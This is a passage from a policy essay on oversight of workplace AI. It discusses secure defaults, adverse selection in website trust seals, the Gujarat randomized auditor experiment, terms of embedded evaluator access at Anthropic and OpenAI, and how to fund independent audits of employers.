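The most useful of these duties would be to provide safe default settings. One model is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which from December 2027 requires makers of many digital products to sell them in a secure default configuration. A logging tool could, by default, record every decision and keep each record for at least six months. A buyer could change these settings, but the tool would record the change and who made it.

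The possible gain from better defaults depends on how many buyers leave the settings alone. Suppose 60% of employers never touch them, and half of the other 40% configure the tool correctly. Then 20% of employers have a proper log if the default is bad, and 80% if it is good. These numbers are invented, but many website owners did leave their consent vendor's presets alone.

Nobody seems to have measured how many customers would undo a safer default. Customers would probably keep one more often for logging than for cookie banners, because employers have less to gain from switching off a log than website owners had from hiding a reject button. A safer default would do little for human review, where the employer chooses the most important setting, the number of cases per day.

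### Seals that attract the wrong applicants

Buyers could also rely on a certificate from someone who has tested the product. Website trust seals show how this can go wrong. Benjamin Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe with other sites. He used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

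Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers trust it already, while a dubious one gains a lot. Unless the certifier checks applicants carefully, dubious shops apply more often than honest ones and get through. A competing seal from the Better Business Bureau had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites that carried it were slightly safer than average.

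The ratings measured general safety and TRUSTe's seal covered privacy policies, so a site could deserve the seal and still send spam. Edelman had also advised SiteAdvisor. But a later case supported his doubts about TRUSTe's checks. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised between 2006 and 2013, and the company paid $200,000 to settle. TRUSTe later renamed itself TrustArc, and its consent platform was one of the five in the 2019 crawl of British websites.

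A certificate also guarantees only what its criteria require. A website owner could buy a Google-certified consent platform and still install a banner that fails the test for minimal compliance, because the industry framework behind the certificate doesn't require a reject option on the first screen.

Germany has tried to address the conflict of interest directly. Since April 2025, its federal data protection commissioner has been able to recognise services that store people's consent choices and pass them on to websites. These services work for visitors, unlike the consent platforms that website owners buy. A recognised service must have no financial interest in whether people consent, and must be independent of companies that have one. The commissioner recognised the first service, Consenter, in October 2025.

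Websites don't have to accept the choices that a recognised service sends, so an owner who earns money from tracking has little reason to connect to one. A recognition scheme for AI oversight products would need to give employers a stronger incentive to use them. Inspectors could, for example, examine employers less often if they used a recognised logging product, provided that recognition depended on published tests and expired when the product changed.

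### The auditors of Gujarat

Testing products would not check employers' own conduct, so somebody would still have to audit that. The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor they chose and paid.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

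- they assigned an auditor to each factory at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee
- other engineers re-measured a random sample of the auditor's readings soon afterwards
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period, and they reported honestly only under the new one. This suggests that the incentives were more of a problem than the auditors' skills or character.

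The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from those that had polluted most. The regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme cases, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

Inspecting factories more often achieved much less. In a related experiment in Gujarat, which the same researchers published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, more than doubling inspections did not significantly reduce factories' average emissions.

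The audit experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the treated factories got all the changes together. A regulator that adopted only random assignment might see a smaller effect. Particles in a chimney also have a legal limit and an instrument to measure them, but there is no comparable instrument for a recruiter's authority to disagree with an AI system. Re-checks would work best for the parts of an AI audit that yield a number, such as the share of invented applications that appear in a log.

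### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers of the most advanced AI models have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators study dangerous model behaviour rather than employers' compliance, but the terms of their access show what AI companies will accept when they write the rules themselves.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives evaluators the broadest access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists conditions for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

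In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of the terms of Apollo Research's agreement.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
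|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to the company's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in preset categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

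OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says the access it has isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

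METR's first major report after its move into Anthropic shows how much a company can withhold without a veto. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The report states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Readers can't judge whether each redaction was necessary, though METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

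Transluce has a right worth copying: it can report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it will do so. It will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For audits under the AI Act, a public authority could receive the full findings instead, so that someone outside the company could check the redactions.

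None of these arrangements matches the Gujarat model. The companies choose their evaluators, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI approves its staff and will decide how much access it gets in the next round. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be cautious in its criticism if it hopes to be invited back. Goodfire's position is more delicate because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

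Randomly assigning auditors to these companies would be difficult because few organisations have the necessary expertise and each project needs months of preparation. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including with funding.

### Who should pay for audits of employers

Audits of ordinary employers could follow the Gujarat system more closely, since checking logs and review times requires less specialised knowledge than checking the behaviour of an unreleased model. Employers that use high-risk AI would pay into a fund, and the authority would assign each audit at random to a firm from an approved list. Under New York's hiring law, by contrast, the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

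A simple condition shows what random assignment adds. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if

q × L > G

where q is the chance that a re-check exposes a false report, L is the cost of losing approval, and G is the gain from pleasing the employer. Suppose pleasing the employer secures next year's audit, worth €5,000, and losing approval would cost the auditor €200,000. The chance of exposure then has to exceed 2.5%. If the authority re-checks one audit in ten and each re-check catches half of the false reports, the chance is 5%, which is enough.

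For a small auditor whose approval is worth only €50,000, the chance would have to exceed 10%, and the same re-checks would fail. With random assignment, the employer can't offer next year's contract as an incentive. A bribe would still be possible, so the authority would need to keep some re-checks.

At €5,000 each, 2,000 audits would cost €10 million, and re-checking a tenth of them at the same price would add €1 million. Each employer would pay €5,500, which is little for a bank but a lot for a firm that hires five people a year. The authority could therefore scale the fee to the number of decisions an employer's system makes.
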